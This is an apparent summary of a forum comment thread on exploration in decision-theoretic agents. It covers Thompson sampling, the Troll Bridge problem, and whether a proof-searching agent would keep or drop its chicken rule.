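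The same commenter defends algorithms that explore, arguing that they need less computation. Given a finite list of candidate Markov decision processes, Thompson sampling takes polynomial time, while the commenter thinks finding the best plan under uncertainty probably does not.

The post's author thought Thompson sampling avoided the objection to exploration steps because it has no separate rule for exploring. The test case is the Troll Bridge problem, in which crossing a bridge is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only to explore. A commenter pointed out that Thompson sampling still randomises over the agent's beliefs. The author accepted that a troll could target it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

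In a further reply, a commenter disputes the prediction that agents would remove their exploration steps. If the steps are useful and the agent can recognise this, it has a reason to keep them. Without the chicken rule, an agent that searches for proofs may be unable to reason about actions it doesn't take, and it could foresee losing that ability if it removed the rule. The commenter thinks it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with such a rule and later decide when to apply it, dropping it in cases like Troll Bridge.
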